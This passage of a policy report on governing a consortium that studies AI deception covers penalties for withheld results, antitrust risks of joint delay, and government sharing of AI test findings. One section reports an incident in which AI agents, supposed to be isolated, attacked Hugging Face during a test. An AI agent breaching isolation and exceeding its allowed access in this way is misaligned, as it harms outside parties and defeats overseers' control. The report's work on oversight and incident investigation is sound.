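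DeVito and other researchers at Oxford built a public website that names the sponsor of each overdue trial and calculates the largest fine the FDA could impose. According to the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker*, the site waits 30 days after the deadline before listing a trial as overdue, in case the register is slow to process the results. A consortium that lists overdue results should allow a similar delay to avoid false accusations.

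Publicity seems to help only a little by itself. The campaign group UAEM wrote to 39 sponsors, using the website's data to press them to report. Their compliance rose by an average of 2.17 per cent between December 2025 and March 2026, and some sponsors did worse, according to UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis*. There was no comparison group of similar sponsors that received no letters, so the rise may have had another cause.

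Funders also neglected their own powers. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, can refuse further grants to those who don't report. Yet a 2022 government audit concluded that NIH had not ensured that all its trials complied, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*. NIH has since sent grantees more than 300 letters about possible breaches. The Dunmore Trust could easily fail to use its powers too, because refusing money to a good research team is unpleasant and may end work that the Trust values. The agreement should therefore apply the penalty automatically and require a vote to waive it.

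### Who decides what an inquiry may examine

When a member is suspected of a serious breach, someone has to decide what the investigators may see and which questions they should answer. If the other members ask only whether Arden deposited every answer from Brook's four sets, the investigators may truthfully clear Arden. Asking more broadly which tests of deception Arden's staff ran during the study could uncover an unregistered fifth set.

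After OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, outside investigators were able to publish serious findings with OpenAI's cooperation. METR and Redwood Research examined the attack and published reports in August alongside OpenAI's own. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, even though they were supposed to be isolated from one another.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, says the investigations produced concrete lessons. But it calls them limited and voluntary, and argues that their narrow scope left important questions unanswered. California officials had decided that the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but European rules do not require an independent investigation. The investigators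 therefore had no law they could use to look further than the company allowed.

GovAI recommends compulsory independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, including those that occur during training or internal use. It also recommends rules on which data a company must preserve, and some legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. A consortium can adopt much of this by contract. The duty to preserve data is especially urgent, because Arden could delete its records during the weeks the members spend arguing about scope.

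Recent government policy leaves companies a good deal of control over their auditors. Six American technology companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026. Reuters reports that they have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor the safety of their models. They also agreed, according to Reuters, to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by the end of January. An auditor that hopes for another contract may hesitate to ask for records the company doesn't want to show.

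The consortium can choose its auditor when it signs the agreement and pay the auditor from the common fund. If someone suspects a breach, the independent directors should write the questions for the auditor after hearing from Arden and the research team. The auditor may add a question if the evidence raises a new issue. Arden can object to showing a trade secret or personal data, but the auditor's report should list every request that Arden refused.

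### From a query to expulsion

The agreement should set out in advance what happens when a member misses a date. DESCA, the European template for research consortia, gives a member 30 days to correct a breach after formal notice. If a substantial breach continues, the other members may end that member's participation. The timetable below adds smaller steps. It follows the earlier rule that a late laboratory must give a reason after 7 days and that the team goes ahead without it after 30.

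| Step | Days late | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 1 | The register's manager asks the responsible person for the missing item and a written reason |
| Notice | 8 | The public list shows the item as overdue, and the member has until day 30 to deliver it |
| Suspension | 31 | The member stops receiving new results and loses its vote on the study; any holdback starts to shrink |
| Release from escrow | 45 | The neutral holder gives the other members whatever the late member deposited |
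| Expulsion | 90 | The independent directors may end the membership |

The first four steps should happen automatically unless the independent directors vote to stop them. Otherwise the consortium may repeat the FDA's experience of having penalties that nobody imposes. Expulsion is hard to reverse, so it should require a vote that excludes the late member and anyone it appointed.

These steps suit Calder better than Arden. If Calder fails to deliver its scores, the neutral holder can release the deposited software on day 45, and the team can repeat the analysis itself. Arden has put no model in escrow. The members can suspend Arden, name it on the public list and publish without its model, but expelling it won't get them the model. They should therefore expel it only if its continued membership harms the study, for example because it keeps access to drafts while contributing nothing.

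To protect honest members, the consortium should pause the penalties if a government order stops Brook from providing its model, as happened to Anthropic in June 2026. It should still keep the missing model on the public list, with the reason beside it. The consortium should immediately suspend a member that deletes data or secretly alters its model during a test, since a week of queries would give that member time to do more damage.

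### Leaving without taking the results

A member facing expulsion may leave first, and a member that has done nothing wrong may run out of money. The remaining members need the results in either case. Under DESCA, a member that leaves must keep granting the access rights it owed the others, as if it had stayed until the end of the project. The deception study could use shorter and more specific terms:

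> A member that wishes to leave must give 60 days' notice and, by the end of that period, deposit every result it holds, including unfinished tests. The remaining members may use and publish all results permanently, and may give the same rights to a replacement member. They may also use the departing member's listed background for up to two years to complete and check the planned tests. The publication clause continues to apply, so the departing member may comment and object within the usual periods but has no other right to delay a paper. These terms also apply to a member that the others expel.

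The second term helps only if the remaining members have copies, so the agreement shouldn't rely on a deposit at the end. If results are deposited automatically during the study, a departing member has little left to take. A court might eventually order Calder to return the scores, but the models they describe could easily be out of use by the time the case ends.

The third term should give the others no more than they need. Calder may refuse to join if leaving would let rivals use its software for any purpose, but it gives up much less by letting them finish the planned tests. For Arden's model, the others could keep access on Arden's own machines until the team completes its current set of questions. If Arden cuts off that access after question 212 of 400, the others can't force Arden to run the remaining 188. But they can publish the 212 answers they have, along with the date Arden stopped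 the test.

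## Keeping the members from delaying together

Suspension, expulsion and the loss of a holdback work only if some member wants the missing item and complains. If Arden, Brook and Calder would all rather wait, nobody complains. They can extend the embargo and waive the penalties without breaking any promise to one another, while the public goes without the results.

Suppose the deception study produces a repair that makes models deceive less often and costs each laboratory 4 million a year to run. A laboratory that uses it takes 3 million a year in sales from each rival that doesn't. If Arden alone uses it, Arden gains 6 million in sales, pays 4 million and ends up 2 million ahead. Whatever its rivals do, each laboratory is 2 million better off using the repair than not using it. But if all three use it, none gains sales from the others, and each is 4 million worse off than if none had started.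 All three would therefore profit from agreeing to wait, while their customers would be left with models that deceive more often.

### The American smog case

In the early 1950s researchers identified cars as a main source of smog. American carmakers responded with joint research through the Automobile Manufacturers Association, and in July 1955 they signed a cross-licensing agreement that let each use the others' patents on pollution controls. The federal government had encouraged them to work together, according to TIME.

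The agreement required the companies to exchange all their technical data on the devices. *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (Real, 1973), a federal court opinion, explains that they also agreed, through an engineering committee, not to publish the data or offer a finished device to the public unless all of them consented. A company with a finished device therefore needed its rivals' permission to sell it.

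The Justice Department sued the association and the four largest carmakers in January 1969, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to hold back pollution controls. One example was a $5 to $10 part, developed by General Motors, that feeds unburned petrol from the crankcase back into the engine. Every company fitted it from the 1963 models onwards, but the department claimed that they could have done so a year earlier and had agreed to wait. It also claimed that executives had falsely called new exhaust controls for the 1966 models technologically impossible, and that the companies had introduced them only because firms outside the car industry had developed similar devices.

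The carmakers denied wrongdoing, and Chrysler warned that the charges would discourage the kind of joint research the government said it wanted. No court tried the claims. A grand jury had investigated for eighteen months without bringing criminal charges (*United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n*, C.D. Cal. 1970). In October 1969 the federal district court approved a consent decree, an enforceable settlement. States and cities wanted the decree to include an admission of liability, which would have helped them claim damages, but the companies refused to settle on those terms.

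The decree barred the companies from conspiring to hold back pollution controls. It also barred them from sharing confidential information about the technology and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to the summary published with *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc.* (Curtis, 1981). In 1981 the Justice Department agreed not to renew the decree, but Judge Jesse Curtis set that agreement aside because the department had skipped the legally required public explanation and comment period.

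The court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) separates joint research from joint delay more clearly. The companies could do lawful research together, but they could not agree to delay installing a device or to restrict one another's choice of installation date. They also could not agree to stop filing individual statements with regulators. If they signed an agreement restricting publicity about their research, they had to send the Justice Department a copy. These terms lasted five years.

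The evidence for a conspiracy is incomplete because the case ended in a settlement. Mother Jones (2000), which is highly critical of the settlement, reports that the grand jury's foreman thought there was much more to the case than the decree suggested. It also describes a leaked Justice Department memo as showing a conspiracy against pollution controls. In 1973, Judge Manuel Real assumed, without deciding, that the companies had made some agreement to delay. He said the cross-licensing agreement was not illegal in itself.

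Real's ruling also shows that courts may be unable to repair the harm from a joint delay. States and cities asked Real to make the companies fit pollution controls to cars they had already sold. He dismissed more than 30 cases, holding that antitrust law allowed him to restore a competitive market but not to clean up smog. An AI consortium should therefore rule out joint delay in its agreement.

### What the German carmakers agreed

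Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, coordinated part of how their diesel cars cleaned exhaust between 2009 and 2014. The cars used selective catalytic reduction, which injects a liquid called AdBlue into the exhaust to break down harmful nitrogen oxides. Using more AdBlue can clean the exhaust better, but it empties the tank sooner.

In June 2009 the companies agreed to use small AdBlue tanks with a range of 10,000 kilometres between refills, according to the European Commission's official summary (2021). They also exchanged figures on how much AdBlue they expected their cars to use. If a tank holds 16 litres, the car can use 1.6 litres per 1,000 kilometres over that range. A company that wanted its cars to use 2.4 litres would need a 24-litre tank, or its customers would have to refill after about 6,700 kilometres. The agreement on tanks therefore made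 it harder for any company to compete by selling a cleaner car.

Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said in the European Commission's *Antitrust* that the companies could have cleaned emissions more than the law required but had avoided competing to do so. AI laboratories could similarly agree to fix how much computing power each uses to check its model's answers for deception. All of them could then meet the legal minimum while none offered customers anything safer.

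In July 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million, as DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021) reports. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had reported the cartel. The law firm Reed Smith (2021) lists the fines as €502.3 million for Volkswagen and €372.8 million for BMW. The Commission had reduced both by 20 per cent because it had never before treated collusion on technical development as a cartel. Unlike the American carmakers, the German companies acknowledged their part when they settled.

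The Commission's competition department also told the companies which joint work it saw no reason to investigate further. Its letter (European Commission, *Case AT.40178*, 2021) gives the department's views rather than a formal decision, but the reasons are useful to anyone drafting a consortium agreement. The last column of the table below applies those reasons to AI.

| What the carmakers did together | Why officials accepted it | A similar step for AI laboratories |
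|---|---|---|
| Developed software for dosing AdBlue | Each company configured it for its own cars | Share detection software but choose their own settings |
| Set minimum quality requirements for parts | Each could demand more | Agree on minimum tests that anyone may exceed |
| Limited their joint development to liquid systems | Each could develop and sell other technology | Study one method together and pursue others alone |
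| Discussed a refill network | They shared demand data only as anonymous totals | Pool incident counts without naming products |
| Prepared a common position on future laws | It was limited to influencing legislation | Answer a government consultation together |

Officials also accepted a standard filler neck, common quality standards for AdBlue and discussions of how to warn drivers to refill. The standard neck let drivers use any pump or bottle, and it didn't limit how well a car cleaned its exhaust. In most of these examples, each company remained free to do better than the others.

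### Where American law stands

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually condemn promises to fix prices, divide markets or limit output without weighing their benefits. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which compares an agreement's benefits to competition with its harms. Felstead thinks most joint testing and incident reporting by AI laboratories would probably be lawful under this rule.

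The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 guarantees joint research ventures a rule-of-reason review. The guarantee applies to making and carrying out a contract, so laboratories that cooperate informally may not get it. Covered activities include experimenting, testing, and collecting and exchanging research information. The act does not cover exchanges of prices and sales figures that the research does not reasonably require, or agreements that restrict how a member markets or provides its products. Arden, Brook and Calder could therefore use the act for their tests, but probably not for a promise to delay a repair.

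Within 90 days of signing, members can also notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law. If someone later wins damages over conduct covered by the notification, the members pay for the actual loss instead of three times that amount. The members may also recover their legal fees if they win. Notification does not make an illegal agreement legal, but it leads to a public notice that names the members and states the venture's purpose.

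The two agencies also issued joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000, but withdrew them in December 2024. The guidelines described "safety zones" for ventures that the agencies presumed lawful. One covered companies with a combined market share of no more than 20 per cent, and another covered research where at least three independent efforts could serve as close substitutes. Felstead notes that neither would have helped the leading AI laboratories much, because the laboratories are too large and too few. The agencies had not replaced the guidelines when Felstead wrote in 2025, so the consortium's lawyer should check for new guidance before the members sign.

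The members can ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which it says whether it currently intends to sue over a proposed venture. The department may decline to say, which could leave the members more worried than before. A favourable answer does not bind the department later or stop customers or competitors from suing.

Felstead suggests several ways to reduce this uncertainty. The agencies could issue new guidelines with a safe harbour for joint safety research, meaning conduct that they would treat as lawful. Congress could exempt the sharing of information about serious AI risks, as it did for cybersecurity threats in 2015. It could also amend the 1993 act to allow agreed pauses in AI development, if the process were transparent, time-limited and open to review.

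The information-sharing exemption would be fairly easy to limit, since it need not cover promises about what a company sells or when. A safe harbour for pauses would be riskier, because companies could use it to protect a delay that mainly saved them money.

### The 2026 argument over an exemption

In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow development of their most advanced models, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Anthropic had already asked the American government in 2024 to explain what kinds of safety coordination are allowed under antitrust law. But three days after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety. He compared their work to cooperation between airlines, according to *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI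 Safety* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal.

Whether the companies need a waiver depends on what they plan to do. Airlines warn one another about dangerous faults, and the companies can probably exchange similar warnings under existing law. An agreement to slow down together is legally much riskier because it limits what competitors produce.

Felstead uses a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to show how the antitrust risk varies with the form of a pause. If each laboratory decides for itself to stop when its model fails a danger test, there is no agreement to challenge. If the laboratories sign a contract to stop together, a court might condemn it without considering its benefits. If each instead signs with the same outside auditor and promises to stop when any laboratory's model fails, Felstead thinks the arrangement might still restrict output, though an independent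 auditor and objective tests would give the laboratories a better defence. A pause required by law would not violate antitrust law.

One economic argument for a common limit comes from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), which models three laboratories that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. They pass through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months when they race, and in 69 months under a rule that binds them all. A laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow only part of the way. These figures come from an illustrative scenario, not measurements of real companies. The common rule also maximises the laboratories' joint payoff and leaves out benefits to customers, so the model can't show whether a pause would be good for the public overall.

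An enforcer might be wary of such an argument because the carmakers in the smog case could also have said that they were acting together in the public interest. An important difference is whether companies delay a dangerous product or the repair that would make it safer. Pausing the training of a model that has failed a danger test might protect the public, while delaying a fix to a model already on sale leaves people exposed. But the two kinds of delay can overlap. Under Alaga and Schuett's proposal, laboratories would also stop publishing related research during a pause, including findings that might help others protect themselves.

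Smaller companies have a different concern, as Aidan Gomez's complaint about a cartel showed. An exemption could make this worse if it let the members exchange useful information and exclude everyone else. The lawsuit over smog controls also accused the carmakers of using their agreement to limit what they paid outside firms for patents.

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrower exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. Claims Journal reported that the proposal had become part of an annual defence bill but that Congress was unlikely to pass any AI legislation before the end of 2026. As described, the exemption covers sharing information, so it would not obviously protect an agreement to slow down.

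### Drafting against joint delay

The deception study does not need an exemption if its members agree to share research and leave each laboratory free to act on it. The clause below, which a competition lawyer should adapt, draws on both car cases.

No member has to wait for another before it repairs a model, adds a safeguard or warns its customers, and members may not agree on dates for doing so. Every safety standard the members adopt is a minimum that any member may exceed. A member may publish its own safety measures and tests of its own models at any time, except for details that the outside panel has restricted as dangerous. A competition lawyer paid from the common fund attends every meeting between two or more laboratories and may stop a discussion. Members may not discuss prices, customers or product release dates unless the lawyer confirms that the study needs the information. The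 consortium posts minutes within 14 days that list who attended, what they decided and what they postponed, marking any omissions and giving the reasons. Each member may give regulators its own view, and any member or employee may report a suspected breach of competition law. Members may not extend an embargo or waive a publication deadline, even unanimously, unless the independent directors approve and publish their reasons.

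Suppose Arden has a repair ready in month 9, Brook in month 12 and Calder in month 15. If they promise to release their repairs together, Arden's customers go six months without protection they could have had, and Brook's go three. Under the first rule, Arden releases its repair in month 9 and can advertise it, which gives Brook and Calder a reason to hurry.

Arden can install the repair and announce it at once, but the panel may need to restrict technical details briefly if Brook's model has the same weakness. A member making an early announcement should also say that the joint study is continuing and when its full results are due, so that readers don't mistake a few favourable figures for the complete findings. The usual review periods still apply to the joint paper.

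The lawyer should attend technical meetings as well as board meetings, because engineers can easily move from discussing how a safeguard works to agreeing how much of it to use. The lawyer can't hear private calls, but outsiders can check the minutes. If the minutes show that all three laboratories received a working repair in March and none had used it by September, a journalist or regulator can ask each laboratory why. Similar delays would not prove an agreement, since each laboratory may have had its own engineering problems.

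The sixth rule protects a member that wants to report the others for delaying results together. Daimler escaped its fine by reporting the cartel, but a confidentiality clause might make Calder's staff think they could not do the same.

The seventh rule matters most when every laboratory wants the delay. Without it, Arden, Brook and Calder could amend their contract to postpone an embarrassing paper the week before it was due. The research team should therefore have its own right to publish on the agreed date. The neutral holder should also have instructions to release the public version of the results on that date, and the laboratories should not be able to withdraw those instructions by themselves.

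## When the members are governments

A government can block publication even when a neutral party holds the results and has firm instructions to publish them. If the holder works on its territory, the government can classify the results as late as the night before their release. A government can also change its policy after an election. The United States helped found the World Health Organization in 1948, gave notice of its withdrawal in January 2025 on the first day of a new presidency, and left a year later.

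If one government withheld or delayed results, the other members would probably have no court to turn to. National courts usually refuse to hear claims about a foreign government's official acts, and the International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states accept its authority. Many joint statements on AI are also not legally binding.

Governments therefore have to rely more on reciprocity, where each shares because it expects something in return and can stop if it gets nothing. They can make this safer by sharing in small steps, called staged exchange, so that none gets far ahead. They can also choose separable projects, whose parts are useful on their own, so the others still have something if one government leaves.

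A government that cuts off its partners may suffer for it later. After the American order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that American companies could lose value if they switched off access so abruptly. KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* (2026) reports that he also promised more money for France's own AI industry in case cooperation broke down. But building a substitute takes years, so the threat of one would not help a study already under way.

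### Why Indonesia stopped sharing flu viruses

For decades, countries sent samples of flu viruses to laboratories in a WHO network, which tracked how the viruses were changing and helped companies make vaccines. In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu, which was killing more people there than in any other country. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian virus. Indonesia had given the virus away but didn't expect to be able to buy enough vaccine in a pandemic.

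WHO guidance from 2005 promised that the network's reference laboratories would not pass a virus to outsiders without permission from the country that supplied it. Endang Sedyaningsih and colleagues set out Indonesia's case in *Towards Mutual Trust, Transparency and Equity in Virus Sharing Mechanism* (2008). They complained that this promise had been broken, and that foreign scientists had analysed Indonesian viruses and given Indonesian scientists little part in the resulting papers.

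Indonesia's refusal to share virus samples put people at risk there and elsewhere. Without recent samples, the WHO's laboratories could not easily tell whether the virus was getting better at spreading between people or whether the planned vaccines still matched it. It is less clear that Indonesia broke a legal duty, because the international health rules that took effect in June 2007 required countries to report dangerous outbreaks but did not expressly mention virus samples.

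Indonesia's fear about vaccines was reasonable. When a different flu virus caused a pandemic in 2009, rich countries had already reserved most of the vaccine, and many poorer countries received donated doses only after the worst had passed.

In May 2011 the WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which links access to viruses with benefits for the countries that supply them. It includes two standard transfer agreements. The first covers laboratories inside the network, which may pass viruses to one another but should not seek patents on them. The second covers companies and other outsiders. A vaccine maker that signs it must choose at least two commitments from a list, such as donating at least 10 per cent of the pandemic vaccine it produces, reserving at least 10 per cent for the WHO at an affordable price, or licensing its technology to manufacturers in developing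 countries.

Companies that use the network also together pay half of its running costs, a share that initially came to about $28 million a year. This money reaches countries before a pandemic, so they don't have to rely entirely on a promise of future vaccine.

The framework partly avoids the difficulty of suing a state. The WHO signs the second agreement with each company, and the two can take a dispute to arbitration. The manufacturer itself promises the vaccine, so Indonesia doesn't have to trust a rich country's government to share it. But no flu pandemic has occurred since 2011, so nobody knows whether governments would let manufacturers export the promised doses while their own citizens were waiting.

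The framework also has a gap that matters for AI. Its duties apply to companies that receive a physical virus, but a company can now make some vaccines from a published genetic sequence. Similarly, if a government shared an AI test, a company could rebuild it from a description and avoid the duty to give something back. That duty should therefore cover anyone who uses the finding, however they obtained it.

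In May 2025 WHO members adopted a Pandemic Agreement that would extend this bargain to other dangerous pathogens. During a pandemic, participating manufacturers would make 20 per cent of their production of vaccines, tests and treatments available to the WHO, at least half of it as a donation. Members left the details to an annex on sharing pathogens and benefits, and countries can't sign the agreement until members adopt the annex. Negotiators had until May 2026 to present it, and they disagreed over whether users of genetic sequences should have to register and accept a contract. Members may have adopted the annex since then, so anyone planning to copy it would need to check its status and terms with the WHO.

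The Indonesian case suggests asking what a government receives before treating its refusal to share as bad faith. Suppose Kenyan testers report that Arden's model gives dangerous advice in Kiswahili, and Arden repairs only the English version. Kenya has then helped Arden and received nothing in return. It might share more readily if Arden promised to repair the Kiswahili version by a fixed date, or if richer members paid for Kenya's testing staff. In September 2026, 22 political leaders called for countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The leaders also want governments to share reports of serious incidents, but their statement is not binding.

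### How the network of AI institutes tests models together

Government bodies from nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The members included the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. By then the British institute had replaced "safety" in its name with "security", and the American one had also dropped "safety".

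American, British and Singaporean experts led the first joint exercise, which the network presented at its launch. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, use of several languages, and whether it invented facts missing from a text it had been given. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that the institutes used testing software Britain and Singapore had already built. The institutes found that small differences in how each of them set up a test could change the results.

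Withholding is harder to detect when national teams test the same model with different settings. If a British team finds that the model deceives people in 10 per cent of cases and a Japanese team finds 14 per cent, one of them may have left out results, or they may only have used different settings. The teams can rule out the second explanation by agreeing on the settings beforehand and exchanging the model's raw answers.

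Singapore led a second exercise in early 2025, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The teams translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The tests covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and resistance to jailbreaks. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The teams also used an AI model to judge the answers, but its ratings did not always match those of human reviewers.

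This project was easy to separate into parts. If the team working on Kiswahili had withdrawn, the network would have lost that language but could still have published the other nine.

A third exercise, in mid-2025, tested AI agents, which carry out tasks such as sending messages or using software. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cyberattacks. The teams mainly wanted to learn how to run such tests, so they put less weight on the models' scores. The United States, which had helped lead the first exercise, is not on the published lists of participants for the second and third. The others could continue without it because several institutes had the necessary staff and software.

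The first two exercises used models that anyone could download, so no company could stop them by cutting off access. This makes the exercises weak evidence of what would happen if the institutes wanted to test Arden's newest model before its release. The network does not appear to have published a rule on who may release joint results, how long a member may object, or whether the others may publish without it. Governments that join a study should agree on these points in writing, even if no court would enforce the agreement.

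### Which research rivals can share most safely

The network's members are mostly friendly, but rivals such as the United States and China also have to ask whether joint research would help the other side. Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks: the work might make AI more capable everywhere, give the rival a particular advantage, reveal other national secrets, or let the rival do deliberate damage. They judge that verification and shared protocols are easier to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations.

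| Area | Why the risk is lower or higher |
|---|---|
| Verification: checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power its training used | Lower: the two sides can limit checks to agreed facts, which rarely helps anyone build a better model |
| Protocols: shared procedures, such as when to report an incident | Lower: the two sides write down what both already know, without entering each other's systems |
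| Infrastructure: shared machines and research software | Higher: a rival could use them to build more powerful models or hide a way to break in |
| Evaluations: tests of what a model can do and how it behaves | Higher: testers may share ways to get more out of a model, reveal what they know about cyberattacks, or need access to unreleased systems |

A tester who gives a rival an evaluation technique for drawing out a model's best performance also gives it a way to improve its models. For example, testers used the instruction to "think step by step" for this purpose, and developers later built the same idea into their products.

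None of the areas is completely safe or unsafe. An inspector who visits a data centre to count its chips may also learn how its guards work. A rival that helps write the checking software could insert a flaw that lets it cheat later, though publishing the code and paying people to find flaws would make this harder. Governments can also push for protocols that favour their own companies. Evaluations are less risky if they avoid subjects such as cyberattacks and instead test whether a model makes false or biased statements.

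Bucknall and colleagues reached this ranking by reasoning through examples rather than measuring what earlier projects leaked. They also left the benefits of each area for later work, and the safest area may be the one where nobody has much to withhold. Two governments that agree on a form for reporting incidents have shown that they can cooperate, but not that either would hand over an embarrassing test result.

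Verification may be more useful against withholding than the other low-risk area. Bucknall and colleagues include in it methods for proving that an audit's reported results are accurate. If such methods worked on the newest models, Arden's government could show, without handing over the model, that it had reported every answer. Many of these methods are still at an early stage, so a consortium can't yet depend on them.

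Rival governments have a Cold War precedent for sharing narrow safety technology. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without permission. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and American officials could explain the early devices without revealing how the weapons worked.

### What the United States and China have agreed

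In September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* explains that such a channel could help if AI agents accidentally entered one country's infrastructure and its government suspected an attack. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the article, said the channel's usefulness would depend on how the text defined an incident and who was at each end.

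The channel is for reporting things that have gone wrong, not for sharing research. Before the two presidents met again in November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That would be closer to joint safety research, although a government can explain how it tests models without revealing what it found.

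At the meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Trump announced that the two countries would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of their contents or when the two sides would negotiate them.

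According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent also said that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI. This goes further than a November 2024 agreement between the two countries, which covered only nuclear weapons. The new agreement limits what each country may do but does not require either to share what it learns. Neither government appears to have announced a commitment to exchange safety findings.

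Their rivalry continued throughout the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, and China objected. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, so the details could still follow.

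American and Chinese university researchers have cooperated more than their governments have. Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety papers, and kept that position. Universities could therefore run a first joint project, though either government could stop it by refusing visas or restricting exports.

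### What the Paris call commits its signatories to share

The written commitments in the Paris call of 9 November 2026 go further. Its signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive results of model evaluations in standard formats and collect them in one public repository. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), which reports the French presidency's account, adds that they agreed to strengthen early warnings and reports of serious incidents. Developers promised to disclose their models' known risks and let qualified independent experts evaluate them. Governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers.

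A shared repository would make it much easier to compare results from different countries. But it is unclear who decides whether a result is sensitive. If each government or company decides for itself, Arden's 31 failures might never appear. A study register like the consortium's would at least show readers that a result was missing.

The French presidency's statement sets no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting, but BetaKit does not list them among the six countries that signed. Japan's prime minister said that states could oversee models in different ways. Governments that disagree on regulation can still share test results if they agree on how to record them.

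### A staged exchange between two states

Suppose two rival states, Easton and Farland, have each written ten reports on weaknesses in AI models. A full set is worth 150 to the state that receives it. The owner loses 50 by handing it over, because the rival learns what the owner's testers can find. A complete exchange would leave each state 100 better off.

If Easton sends all ten reports first, Farland can keep its own and gain 150, while Easton loses 50. They can reduce this risk by exchanging one report at a time. If the reports are equally valuable, the receiver gains 15 from each and the sender loses 5. Easton sends its first report and waits. If Farland sends nothing back, Easton stops, having lost 5 instead of 50. Farland has avoided losing 5 but given up nine more exchanges that would each have brought it a net gain of 10.

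The last exchange needs extra protection. Once Farland has Easton's tenth report, it no longer has a reason to send its own. Easton can foresee this and refuse to send the tenth, which makes the ninth exchange the last, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier exchange. The states can avoid this by sending their final reports to a neutral third party that releases them only when it has both. They could also plan another project that both want, so that a state that withholds its final report risks losing that project.

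The holder could handle all ten reports at once, but it may not be able to tell whether they are any good. Exchanging them in stages gives Easton time to repeat some of Farland's tests before sending more of its own reports.

The method can fail when one finding holds most of the value. Suppose each state's seventh report describes a weakness shared by every model. That report is worth 96, and the sender loses 32 by handing it over. Each of the other nine is worth 6, and the sender loses 2. The total value is still 150 and the total loss is still 50. The table shows Farland's choice after Easton has sent its seventh report.

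| | Ten equal reports | One report with most of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to Farland of sending its seventh report | 5 | 32 |
| Gain to Farland from the three exchanges still to come | 30 | 12 |
| Farland's better choice | Send it | Stop |

With the uneven reports, Easton loses 32 on the seventh exchange, more than the 24 it gained from the first six. Dividing the important report into smaller pieces may not help. If the report contains one sentence that disables every model's safeguards, half of that sentence may be useless, and sending the rest would reveal everything.

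The states could exchange the most valuable reports first, when both still have the most to gain from continuing. Farland would then give up 32 to keep nine later exchanges worth 36. But if it sees a one-in-five chance that an election in Easton will end the project right after the first exchange, those later exchanges are worth only 28.8 to it, and it would do better to stop sharing. Swapping the two valuable reports through the neutral holder is safer. If the states don't yet know which reports will matter most, they should agree to this before they start testing.

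A staged exchange also fails when one side has too little to offer. Suppose each of Easton's reports is worth 15 to Farland, each of Farland's is worth only 3 to Easton, and each country loses 5 for every report it provides. Easton then loses 2 on every exchange and will refuse. If Farland adds money or computing time worth 4 each time, Easton gains 2 and Farland still gains 6. If Farland is too poor to add this, a third country that wants the findings could provide it instead.

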